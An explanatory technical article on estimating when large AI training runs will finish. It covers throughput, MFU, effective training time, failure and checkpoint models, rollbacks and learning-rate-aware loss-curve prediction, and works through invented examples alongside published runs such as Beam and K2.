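# Predicting when a large AI training run will finish, and why the estimate moves

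## What it means to forecast the end of a training run

A training run is a single effort to train an artificial intelligence model, including any interruptions and restarts. A large run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists 95 days for GPT-4 and 89 for Llama 3.1-405B. During the run, the people in charge keep updating an estimate of the time left or the finishing date, called the ETA. The ETA can change a lot, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where the first estimate was about two years.

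The formula for an ETA is simple, but the estimate is hard to get right because most of the inputs are uncertain in the first days and people use "finish" to mean at least four different events.

### What happens during a run

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During pre-training, the long first phase, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The software computes the loss over a batch of many stretches, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss a little. Each such update is a step. The number of tokens per batch multiplied by the number of steps gives the length of the phase in tokens. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence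 used batches of 33.6 million tokens and took 450,000 steps, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens.

Work on this scale needs many chips at once. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 graphics processing units (GPUs). One GPU at the same speed would have needed about 260 years. The chips divide each batch and the model itself among them, and they must exchange results before the next step can begin. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping runs going through interruptions, explains that any slowdown therefore spreads to the entire cluster. A straggler, which is a machine that works but slowly, slows all the others. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a large run as one job in lockstep across thousands of machines, which stops if any one of them fails.

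A run that fails can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. The checkpoint holds the parameters, the running averages used to compute the next updates, and the run's place in the data. A full checkpoint of Beam took up 7.7 terabytes, and the software saved one every 250 steps, or roughly every twelve minutes at the run's average speed.

After a failure, an automatic system, or less often an engineer, reloads the latest checkpoint and resumes training. The K2 Team call this a restart, and they lose at most the 250 steps since the last save. They call a return to an earlier checkpoint a "rollback", which discards more steps. Teams usually roll back because the loss has jumped upwards and jumps again when they replay the last few minutes of training, even though the machines may be working properly. They then return to a checkpoint from well before the jump.

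Long runs also stop for administrative reasons. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses two research clusters at Meta where no job may last longer than seven days, and the scheduler may interrupt a job for more urgent work once it has run for two hours. A run of several weeks on such a cluster has to be split into separate jobs, sometimes with a wait in the queue between them.

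### Four finishing lines

The end of pre-training usually means the point when the planned tokens are used up. The team fixes the number of tokens in advance, as it does for some shorter stages. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a later stage with a target of about 100 billion tokens, which took 64 GPUs about seven days. The number is hard to change partly because of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter updates are over the run. Beam's schedule follows a cosine curve down to a thousandth of its peak at the last planned step. A run cut short under such a schedule stops while its updates are still large and misses the improvement from the small final ones. The K2 Team held the rate constant to the end of pre-training in all but its smallest model, then got the effect of a declining rate by averaging the last few checkpoints and lowering the rate in the next stage. This makes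 it easier to stop early or continue past the planned end.

A team could also decide to stop once the loss is good enough. No one can set a firm date for that in advance, and even a late estimate is sensitive to the exact threshold because the loss curve flattens. In the second phase of the K2 flagship's pre-training, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, reached 1.01 by step 50,000, and averaged 0.98 over the final 1,000 of 240,000 steps. The last 0.03 of that decline took nearly four fifths of the phase. If the team had been waiting for a threshold, moving it by a hundredth or two could have shifted the date by tens of thousands of steps. The threshold would also have had to specify the data, since the same model's loss had averaged 0.88 just before the team switched to a new mixture of text.

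Pre-training leaves a model that continues text but does not yet do much that a customer would pay for. Next there is often a middle stage on more carefully chosen data, then post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces what succeeded. These later stages used to be short, but no longer are. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days, and its main reinforcement-learning campaign then took about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs. Reflection AI reports that the model's abilities were still improving with more computing, with "no sign of a plateau", so the team chose to end the campaign before the gains ran out. The K2 flagship's post-training took 13.3 days and ended with fine-tuning aimed at weaknesses that the team found only by testing the model it had built up to then. The K2 figures also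 leave out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran small experiments or waited in a queue, so the stage durations add up to less than the calendar time.

Developers also decide when to release a model, and that decision is less constrained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers alternating between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications, then building it into a product with filters, tools and an interface. A company may use the finished system internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A release date is therefore subject to all the uncertainty of training, plus uncertainty about testing, product plans and competition. Two people can give dates months apart for "when the model will be done" and both be right, because one means when training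 reaches the last planned token and the other means the launch.

### The basic formula

For the planned tokens, which are the only one of these endings with a fixed quantity behind it, the calculation is:

$$\text{days left} = \frac{\text{remaining tokens}}{\text{throughput while working} \times \text{ETTR} \times 86{,}400}$$

Remaining tokens are the planned total minus the tokens already reflected in the model's current state. Throughput is the number of tokens the run processes per second while it is working. ETTR, the effective training time ratio, is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes lasting progress. The constant 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

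Throughput depends on the chips and on how well the software uses them. Engineers express the second part as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication.) *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard relation: MFU is tokens per second, times the operations needed per token, divided by the peak speed. Turned round, it yields throughput:

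$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{MFU} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip}}{\text{operations per token}}$$

Beam is a convenient example because Reflection AI published every input. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about 140 billion operations. Each GPU has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. In steady running the MFU was 21%, so the 6,144 GPUs together processed about 20.7 million tokens per second. At that speed, without interruptions, the 23.8 trillion tokens would have taken 13.3 days.

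The run took 21.9 days. An engineer who divided the planned number of tokens by the machines' speed on a good day would have predicted about 13.4 days, which is more than a week too short, even though the number of tokens was exactly as planned. The run returned to full speed slowly after each restart, which lowered its average MFU over all executed steps to 18% and added about 2.2 days. Reflection AI puts the share of time spent on lasting progress at 77.0%, and the rest added another 4.6 days, bringing the total to 20.2. The company used the cluster for other purposes during the remaining 1.7 days.

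ETTR needs some care, since organisations count it differently. Kokolis and Kuchnik's group at Meta divide productive running time by all the time in which the job was either running or waiting in the queue. They subtract three kinds of unproductive running: retraining what was lost since the last checkpoint, starting up again after an interruption, and saving the checkpoints. Their measure tries to leave out failures caused by users' own code. Reflection AI calls its version "goodput" and counts the time spent on steps that survive into the final model. For recommendation systems, *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) sets out the same idea from the side of the losses:

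$$\text{effective share} = 1 - \frac{\text{start-up time} + \text{number of failures} \times \text{recovery time}}{\text{total elapsed time}}$$

This version is useful for planning because engineers can try to reduce each term. But one organisation's ratio can't be used in another's estimate without adjustment. If the ratio excludes time spent in the queue, for example, the estimate for a run on a crowded cluster will be too short.

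### What moves an ETA

Speed is the most visible influence. Reflection AI cut the time per step by 10% by replacing one small routine that was delaying communication between chips. Speed can also fall without any fault. When the company moved on to training Beam on very long documents, MFU dropped to a median of 7.7%, so the speed of pre-training is a poor guide to the speed of later stages.

Lost time comes from failures, repairs and deliberate pauses. The amount depends on the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average time a run works before a failure interrupts it, and on how long each recovery takes. Beam's pre-training went through 103 recoveries. In half of them, the first new step was running within 9.7 minutes, but a typical restart lost about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. For the last fifth of the steps, the engineers relaunched the run with a set of repairs,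 and the productive share of time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. With the same chips running at the same speed, an increase of that size shortens the remaining time by about a fifth.

Repeated work is harder to see from outside, because the machines are busy throughout. After a rollback, the count of remaining tokens goes up. The deepest of the K2 flagship's 40 pre-training rollbacks erased 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, close to 1% of the plan. In one stretch, the run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500, and got past the problem only after going back to step 200,000. In the formula, the remaining tokens should include work already erased, and ETTR should account for work the team expects to lose later. Counting the same loss in both places makes the estimate too long.

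The last influence is a change of goal, which no measurement of the machines will reveal. Foreman's group at Argonne trained one model of two billion parameters on 4.67 trillion tokens and called it complete. They trained a second model of that size on two further data mixtures, reaching 7.77 trillion tokens, which their table lists as 166%. Even a perfect forecast of when such a run would reach 100% would have been little help in predicting when it would stop.

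### Who relies on the estimate, and what evidence there is

Engineers use the ETA to judge repairs. A relaunch that takes an hour is clearly worth it with two weeks to go but may not be on the last afternoon. Whoever books the chips needs to know when they will be free, especially on busy clusters with little spare capacity. Both of the Meta clusters were fully loaded, and Kokolis and colleagues describe any downtime there as a cause of excessive queueing. Product teams plan launches around the date, and safety teams use it to schedule their tests, which need a model that has stopped changing. Outside forecasters, who usually have the least information, want the date to help them guess when the next generation of models will arrive.

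Evidence on how ETAs behave comes from several sources. Calculations convert speeds and failure rates into dates, and are only as good as those inputs. Experiments with short trial runs and early loss curves test how well the start of a run predicts the rest. A few developers have published logs of whole runs, and operators of large clusters have measured how often machines fail and how speed changes over time. Some insiders have described how their own estimates changed. Research on other large projects, such as those in construction and software, is less directly relevant but covers many more cases. The last source is the public record of dates that companies announced and then met or missed.

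Almost all of this material was written after the training runs ended. Companies rarely publish the successive estimates they made during a run, and many do not publish its final duration either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, includes the duration of the final training run and a roadmap of upcoming models, but has no item for forecasts made during a run. Companies are also disclosing less in general. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year to 41 out of 100, and that the share of companies willing to submit their own report fell from 74% to 30%. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models.

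The best-documented runs therefore come from developers who chose to be open, and these are seldom the runs whose finishing dates outsiders most want to know. Even these developers' records omit their own forecasts. The K2 Team released training logs for all six of their models, so anyone can work out what a simple extrapolation would have predicted on any given day, but the logs don't include what the team expected.

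## Calculations: turning speed and failure rates into a finishing date

Before a run starts, planners can't measure its throughput or ETTR, so they estimate both from the hardware and from experience with other runs. They then use a short calculation to get a finishing date. Once the run is under way, ten bad days can push the result of the same calculation to more than a year and a half, and one repair can remove most of that time.

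### The estimate before launch

The usual calculation divides the total number of operations by the number the cluster can do in a day:

$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{total operations}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{MFU} \times 86{,}400}$$

The total is again about six operations per token for each parameter in use. (The engineers of BLOOM, a model that an international collaboration trained in 2022, planned with a version of this formula.)

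In an invented example, a team wants to train a model with 240 billion parameters on 12,000 billion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The team has 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second, and expects an MFU of 40%. Together the chips do 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, enough to process 120 billion tokens a day, so the run takes 100 days.

The team chooses the parameters and tokens, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, so the MFU is the main guess in the formula. If the MFU is 36% instead of 40%, the run takes 111 days. The formula also leaves out lost time, so the team still has to divide the result by an expected ETTR, as with Beam.

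### Predicting the speed

Instead of guessing the MFU, engineers can use a performance model, a program that predicts how long one training step will take. It typically estimates the duration of each computation and data transfer in the step, then adds them up, allowing for overlap. Dividing the number of tokens in a batch by the step time gives the throughput.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MoFa*, tested a program of this kind on six set-ups with 64 to 1,024 chips. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 chips, it predicted 27.83 seconds per step against a measured 27.94, an error of 0.4%. On 1,024 chips the error was 2.3%. All six predicted times were too short. The error may grow with scale because the program takes network transfer speeds from a small cluster and adjusts them by an empirical factor for a large one.

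Other programs do about as well in their developers' tests. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) describes an emulator whose error averaged 0.58% and never exceeded 1.98% on 512 to 2,048 GPUs. The average was 0.65% when the test clusters included machines known to be slow. But Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LM-SimBench* that published errors are hard to compare, because each team tests on different hardware, software and models. When they ran two well-known programs on the same six configurations of a small model, vTrain was off by 1.86% and Calculon by roughly 8.8%. Calculon works from equations, whereas vTrain had the benefit of timings from ten other configurations on the same cluster. A team planning for a cluster it hasn't built yet has no such timings.

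An error of 2% in step time moves a 100-day estimate by about two days, which is small compared with the effect of what these programs leave out. Most of them give every operation a fixed duration. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a median step of 19.3 seconds in a real run on more than 64,000 GPUs, with 5% of steps taking less than 17.6 seconds and 5% taking more than 21.6. Each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so a fast chip can't make up for a delay on another. The paper's own program draws durations at random from measured distributions, and it predicted the 95th percentile of step time to within 5.4%. Variation between steps hardly affects the finishing date, because a day contains about 4,500 steps and the average settles quickly. But a program with fixed durations may predict too low an average, and that error is repeated in every step.

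The larger omissions are outside the step. Zhao and colleagues add a calculation for failures and report total durations, but they compare only step times and computing speeds with measurements, and don't check the totals against a completed run. Their table also appears to list the dataset as 15 trillion tokens, while its step counts and batch sizes imply one or two trillion. In a real plan, a mistake like that would matter far more than any error in the step time.

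### From failures to an expected ETTR

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint after every $t$ minutes of training, and each save pauses training for $s$ minutes. Failures occur every $M$ minutes on average ($M$ is the MTBF). After each failure, the run takes $r$ minutes to restart and must redo the work done since the last checkpoint. If failures are equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, the lost work averages $t/2$ minutes.

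Let $R$ be the productive time and $W$ the total elapsed time. The number of saves is $R/t$ and the number of failures is $W/M$, so

$$W = R + \frac{R}{t}\,s + \frac{W}{M}\left(r + \frac{t}{2}\right)$$

Collecting the terms in $W$ on one side and dividing gives the expected ETTR:

$$\text{ETTR} = \frac{R}{W} \approx \frac{1 - \dfrac{r + t/2}{M}}{1 + \dfrac{s}{t}}$$

Kokolis and colleagues derive this formula, along with a longer version that includes time in the queue. It holds only when the loss per failure is much smaller than the MTBF. Within that range, they found it accurate to about 5% against a simulation, even for jobs on 8,000 GPUs. The longer version also agreed fairly well with the records of real jobs at Meta, with an ETTR of about 0.9 for jobs of 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs on the larger cluster. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meta had no reliable way to track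 saves and restarts across its clusters. The researchers instead assumed five minutes for each and the best possible interval between saves, both when applying the formula and when calculating ETTR from the job records.

The inputs for the invented run have to come from other people's clusters. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, from Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B. With 5,000 chips, that is one failure every ten hours. If a restart takes 30 minutes and the run saves every 35 minutes, each failure loses an average of 47.5 minutes out of 600, or about 8%. If each save takes one minute, saving uses about another 3%, so the ETTR is just under 90%. Even at full planned speed, the 100-day run would take about 112 days.

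The estimated finishing date also depends on which source supplies the failure rate. Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, recommend counting failures per machine-hour of use, because 2,000 machines running for one hour face the same risk as 1,000 running for two. The two Meta clusters used the same type of GPU and the same basic design, but had 6.50 and 2.34 failures per thousand machine-days. At those rates, the invented run's 625 eight-chip machines would have a failure every 5.9 or 16.4 hours, giving an ETTR of 84% or 93% and a run of 119 or 108 days.

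The restart time is just as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues assume that recovery takes under four minutes on average, based on past data from a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that loading the checkpoint and data at the start of a session took an average of 33 minutes on a 504-GPU cluster.

### How often to save

A team can't choose when machines fail, but it can choose the interval between checkpoints. Frequent saves take up time, and infrequent ones mean more repeated work after each failure. The share of time lost to the two together is approximately

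$$L(t) = \frac{s}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

The loss is smallest where the derivative is zero, that is, where $-s/t^2 + 1/(2M) = 0$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{2\,s\,M}$$

Engineers call this the Young/Daly interval, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who extended the analysis in 2006. For the invented run, it is the square root of 2 × 1 × 600, or 34.6 minutes, so the team saves every 35 minutes.

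Restart time doesn't affect the best checkpoint interval, because a restart takes equally long whatever the interval, but it still has to go into the ETA. For Llama 3.1-405B, Epoch AI calculates that saving for about 2.5 seconds every four minutes would lose 2.1% of the time to saving and repeated work alone. Epoch AI separately estimates that a recovery takes roughly five minutes, which would add another 2.7% with a failure every three hours. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes restarts and gives the total loss at the best interval, relative to productive time, as $\sqrt{2s/M} + r/M$. For the invented run, that is 5.8% for saving and repeated work plus 5% for restarts.

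The derivation assumes that failures are memoryless, meaning that the chance of a failure in the next hour is the same however long the run has gone without one. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHOENIX*, warn that real failures can come in bursts, and suggest replacing the half-interval average with the distribution of lost work from actual failure records. Lablup found that operators on its cluster stopped some runs on purpose shortly after a checkpoint, losing only a few minutes of work, while unexpected failures often came later and lost two or three hours.

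The exact interval between saves has little effect on the finishing date. With a save time of 18 seconds and an MTBF of 56.2 hours, the best interval for the main phase of Lablup's run was 44.9 minutes, but the actual interval was three times as long, at 133.5 minutes. Saves and repeated work therefore took 2.2% of the time instead of about 1.3%, a difference of less than a day over 100 days. Variants of the formula give similar answers. *SPARe* (2026) argues that Young/Daly suits runs where repeated work is the main loss, and cites another formula for runs where restarts dominate. For the invented run, that formula gives 37 minutes, and the one in *MoFa* gives 33.

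### When failures come fast

Suppose the invented run starts with several faulty machines that interrupt it every 58 minutes instead of every ten hours, while saves and restarts stay the same. A typical failure now takes up 47.5 of every 58 minutes, so the ETTR formula above, which would give 18%, no longer applies.

Graziani and colleagues derive a formula that doesn't need failures to be rare. In units of time instead of machine-hours, it is

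$$\text{ETTR} = \frac{t/M}{e^{\,r/M}\left(e^{(t+s)/M} - 1\right)}$$

This gives 42%. Xie and colleagues use a simpler approximation, the MTBF divided by the sum of the MTBF and the time lost to each failure, which gives 54%. The same inputs can therefore give 18%, 42% or 54%, depending on the formula. The 18% figure counts a full restart for every failure, even one that happens halfway through another restart, while the 54% figure ignores failures during recovery. With a failure every ten hours, the three formulas agree to within about a percentage point, so the choice of formula is easy to overlook until failures become frequent.

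Saving more often would help this run only a little. The Young/Daly interval for an MTBF of 58 minutes is 11 minutes, and switching to it would raise the ETTR only from 42% to 49%, because each restart would still take half an hour. Graziani and colleagues also show that the square-root rule stops working when failures become very frequent compared with the time a save takes. The best interval then approaches the MTBF.

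The largest clusters can be in this range without any unusual fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) assumes a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stops the whole job for ten minutes, only 44% of the time is effective. The paper proposes dividing the machines into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that 11 can keep training while one recovers. In a test of this method, the whole job stopped for only about three minutes, which raises the calculated effective time to 80%. The 44% is probably too high because it leaves out repeated work. Xie and colleagues note that with a checkpoint every 100 steps and 20 seconds per step, each failure would also erase almost 17 minutes of training. When this loss is added to the ten-minute stop, the simple ETTR formula gives a negative result, while the formula from Graziani and colleagues gives about 20%.

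### Ten bad days and a repair

The faulty machines are also stragglers, so they slow the whole run. For the first ten days, the run's speed while working is 40% of the plan and its ETTR is 42%. Multiplying these gives about 17% of the planned progress, or about 20 billion tokens a day instead of 120 billion. After ten days the run has processed 200 billion tokens, with 11,800 billion to go. The naive ETA, which divides the remaining tokens by the average rate since the start, is 590 more days.

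Then the engineers find and replace the faulty machines. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of cluster reliability, explains why this can be so effective. Random failures are usually unavoidable, but a small proportion of servers cause most systematic failures, and operators can stop using those servers. In the invented run, speed and ETTR both rise to 90%. The run now processes 97.2 billion tokens a day and has 121 days left. The estimate has fallen by 469 days, although less than 2% of the work is done.

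Neither improvement alone would have shortened the ETA this much. If only the speed had risen to 90%, the ETA would have been 260 days. If only the ETTR had risen, it would have been 273 days. The ETA depends on the product of speed and ETTR, so a forecaster who hears about only one of them will be far off.

The size of the fall also depends on how slow the run was to begin with. Time left is the remaining work divided by the rate, so a given gain in tokens per day saves much more time on a slow run. Going from 20 to 40 billion tokens a day cuts the time left from 590 days to 295, but the same gain after the repair would save only 21 days. A very long ETA early in a run shows that the run is going badly at the moment, but an ordinary repair can remove most of that time.

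### Which rate to use

The naive ETA is slow to reflect the repair because the ten bad days stay in the average. The alternative is to divide the remaining tokens by a recent rate. The table shows both estimates for the invented run, assuming it keeps its repaired speed and finishes on day 131.

| Day | Tokens done (billions) | Days left, average rate since start | Days left, rate since repair |
|---|---|---|---|
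| 10, before repair | 200 | 590 | – |
| 20 | 1,172 | 185 | 111 |
| 30 | 2,144 | 138 | 101 |
| 60 | 5,060 | 82 | 71 |
| 100 | 8,948 | 34 | 31 |

On day 20, the naive ETA is still 74 days too long. It falls from 590 days to 185 in ten days, then keeps falling by more than one day per day for months. Someone who watched only that number would think the engineers were steadily improving the run, but nothing has changed since day ten. If a run starts well and then slows down, the naive ETA stays too short.

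A recent rate is noisy, however. At one failure every ten hours, the repaired run averages 2.4 failures a day, but about one day in ten has none and about one in ten has five or more. On day 20, an ETA based on a single day without failures would be 103 days, and one based on a day with five would be 123. Averaging over a week reduces the typical error to between two and three days.

The team can avoid part of the difficulty by estimating speed and ETTR separately. The speed estimate settles within hours, because a day contains thousands of steps. ETTR depends on failures, which are much rarer than steps, so estimating it takes a longer window, ideally one that starts at the last known repair. An outsider who knows only the total number of tokens processed can't separate the two, and usually doesn't know when the last repair was.

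### Planning with an uncertain rate

Sometimes the team doesn't know which rate to expect. Suppose 6,000 billion tokens remain, and the run will process 100 billion a day if a planned repair works and 50 billion a day if it doesn't. The run will then take either 60 or 120 more days, and if both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 90. Dividing the remaining tokens by the average rate, 75 billion a day, underestimates this at 80 days.

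The gap arises because duration is inversely proportional to the rate. Compared with the 80-day estimate, the bad outcome adds 40 days, while the good one removes only 20. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, and it applies whenever the rate is uncertain. Putting a best guess for the speed into the formula therefore gives a date that is too early on average, even if the guess is unbiased. Calculating a duration for each possible rate and averaging the durations corrects this. The bias is largest at the start of a run, when the range of plausible rates is widest.

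### Chance or a real change

If the number of failures doubles from one week to the next, engineers need to know whether something has broken or the increase could be chance. When failures are independent and occur at a steady underlying rate, the count over a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, so its typical relative error is one over the square root of the expected count.

Lablup's run had one failure per 56 hours, or about three a week, so a failure rate estimated from one week has an error of 58%. Six or more failures would occur by chance in about one week in twelve, so a doubling is weak evidence that the rate has risen. Llama 3.1-405B had one interruption per 2.78 hours, including planned stops, or about 60 a week, which gives an error of 13%. A jump from 60 to 120 would practically never happen by chance. If failures come in bursts, both errors are larger than the formula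 gives, because ten failures with the same cause provide about as much information as one.

Neither error changes the finishing date much. On Lablup's cluster, each failure took about an hour and a half of repeated work and loading, which adds up to 2.7% of the time at that failure rate. A 58% error in the number of failures would shift a 100-day estimate by a day and a half. For Llama 3.1-405B, Epoch AI's figures imply about seven minutes lost per failure, and a 13% error would shift the estimate by half a day.

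A change in the underlying failure rate can shift the finishing date substantially. By day 20 of the invented run, the engineers have seen about 24 failures since the repair, so their estimate of the rate has an error of about 20%, which translates to two days on the finishing date. Even if they knew the rate exactly, random variation in the number of remaining failures would move the date by about half a day. But if the rate doubled and stayed there, the run would take nine days longer, and the engineers could not have predicted the doubling from the failures they had counted up to day 20.

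Failure rates often change. Kokolis and colleagues report that the rate on the larger of two Meta clusters ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per thousand machine-days within a year. The causes included a driver bug, later fixed, and a spell of bad network links on a few machines. Epoch AI adds that new hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period because of manufacturing flaws and installation problems. Even a precise failure count from a new cluster's first weeks may therefore be a poor guide to its later failure rate.

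## Experiments: what trial runs and early loss curves predict

The calculations so far assume that the number of remaining tokens is fixed, but the team can change it, usually because of the loss. If the loss jumps, engineers may roll back and repeat several days of work. If it is clearly worse than they expected, they may restart with different settings, add more data or give up on the run. Someone who could predict the loss early could therefore anticipate changes to the finish date that don't show up in the throughput.

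The later a team notices a fault, the more training it has to repeat. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a run at the chip company Cerebras Systems that trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on roughly 420 billion tokens. Something went wrong about 60% of the way through, but the loss didn't visibly rise until after 90%. A team that notices such a fault at 90% and goes back to 60% has to repeat 30% of the run, which is 30 days of a 100-day run.

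### Why an early loss curve misleads

While the learning rate stays constant, the loss roughly follows a power law, $L(s) = L_0 + A\,s^{-\alpha}$, where $s$ is the number of steps. It falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly towards $L_0$, which it never quite reaches. Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss then drops again because smaller updates let the parameters settle near good values instead of repeatedly overshooting them. A curve fitted only to the first few weeks would therefore overestimate the final loss.

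Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, add a term for this second drop:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_s, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{s} d_k\,\frac{1-\lambda^{s-k+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, and $d_k$ is the drop in the rate between step $k-1$ and step $k$. $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. $S_2$ grows as the rate comes down. The constant $\lambda$, 0.999 in the paper's experiments, spreads the effect of each cut over roughly the next thousand steps, because the loss responds to rate changes with a delay.

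For a model with 594 million parameters, the fitted values are $L_0 = 2.628$, $A = 0.429$, $\alpha = 0.550$ and $C = 0.411$. Suppose a run of 60,000 steps keeps the learning rate at 0.0002 for 54,000 steps, then lowers it linearly to zero. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 3.02 at step 6,000, 2.79 at step 30,000 and 2.74 at step 54,000. The loss then falls to 2.67 in the last 6,000 steps, a bigger drop than in the 24,000 steps before them. A forecaster who extends the curve from the constant phase would expect the loss to reach 2.70 at about step 128,000, but the run reaches it at about step 58,000.

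The same effect makes a healthy long run look bad next to a shorter, finished run that used the same number of tokens, because only the finished run has had its final drop in loss. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that the usual scaling laws are biased in the middle of a run because researchers fit them to the final losses of completed runs.

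One remedy is to measure the drop directly. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, did this while training an 8-billion-parameter model. It periodically lowered the learning rate for a short time to see how good the model really was, then raised it again. A fixed correction may also be enough. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies diffusion models, a less common type that refines a whole passage repeatedly. It reports that lowering the rate at the end improved the final loss by a nearly constant 2.45%, about the same as the 2.4% improvement from 60,000 steps at a constant rate in the example above.

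Short trial runs may also be misleading about longer ones. Google's guide for engineers, *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, suggests that trials at about 10% of the full length can answer many questions, but warns that their conclusions may not hold even at 20%. The learning-rate schedule is among the settings least likely to carry over to a longer run.

### How accurate the corrected curves are

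Tissue's group fitted their formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the loss curves of runs three times as long under schedules they had not used in the fit, including one that repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it. The average error was about 0.2%.

Luo and colleagues use a more detailed correction, in which each cut to the learning rate brings its own gradual benefit:

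$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t) + S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1 - \left(C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t) + 1\right)^{-\beta}\right]$$

Here $t$ counts steps after the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during the warm-up, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. The benefit of a learning-rate cut is proportional to the cut's size, and it approaches its full value along a power law. The researchers fitted the formula to three runs of at most 24,000 steps and tested it on unseen schedules of up to 72,000 steps. For models with 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error was between 0.12% and 0.19%, and the worst was between 0.4% and 0.7%. The formula from Tissue's group was slightly less accurate on the same test, with average errors of 0.14% to 0.25%.

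Both tests used small models, but later work covers a wider range. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) finds that the final loss of a 100-million-parameter model forms a straight line when plotted against $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the run in steps. The line holds for runs longer than about 2,500 steps, and it remained accurate when extended to runs about 80 times as long. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) extends the theory to runs that also change the batch size during training.

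A team can use loss predictions with a 0.2% error to check whether a run is on course, but the same error is large when converted to time. In the 60,000-step example, the loss under a constant learning rate falls by only about 0.001 per thousand steps near the end, so a 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to about 5,500 steps, or 9% of the run. These formulas are therefore much better at predicting the loss on a given date than the date on which the loss will reach a given value.

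### Using smaller models as a reference

A formula needs data from the run itself or from a similar one. A team can instead train small models with the same recipe and use their loss curves as a template. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, showed that curves from models of different sizes become almost identical after a simple rescaling:

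$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - L_0}{L(T) - L_0}$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of the run completed and $T$ is its full length. The rescaled curve starts high and always ends at 1.

Their explanation for a constant learning rate takes a few lines. Suppose the loss of a model with $p$ parameters after $t$ tokens is $L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$, in suitable units. For a fixed amount of computing, which is proportional to $t \times p$, the lowest loss occurs where $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu p^{-\nu}$. If every model trains for this best length, then $t^{-\mu}$ at the end of the run equals $r\,p^{-\nu}$, with $r = \nu/\mu$, and the rescaled curve is

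$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}p^{-\nu} + p^{-\nu}}{r\,p^{-\nu} + p^{-\nu}} = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}$$

The model's size has cancelled out, so a small model and a large one follow the same curve. In experiments on chess games and small images, using models with only 10 to 80 million parameters, the curves matched even more closely when the learning rate declined. For much of the run, models of different sizes then differed less than repeated runs of a single model usually do.

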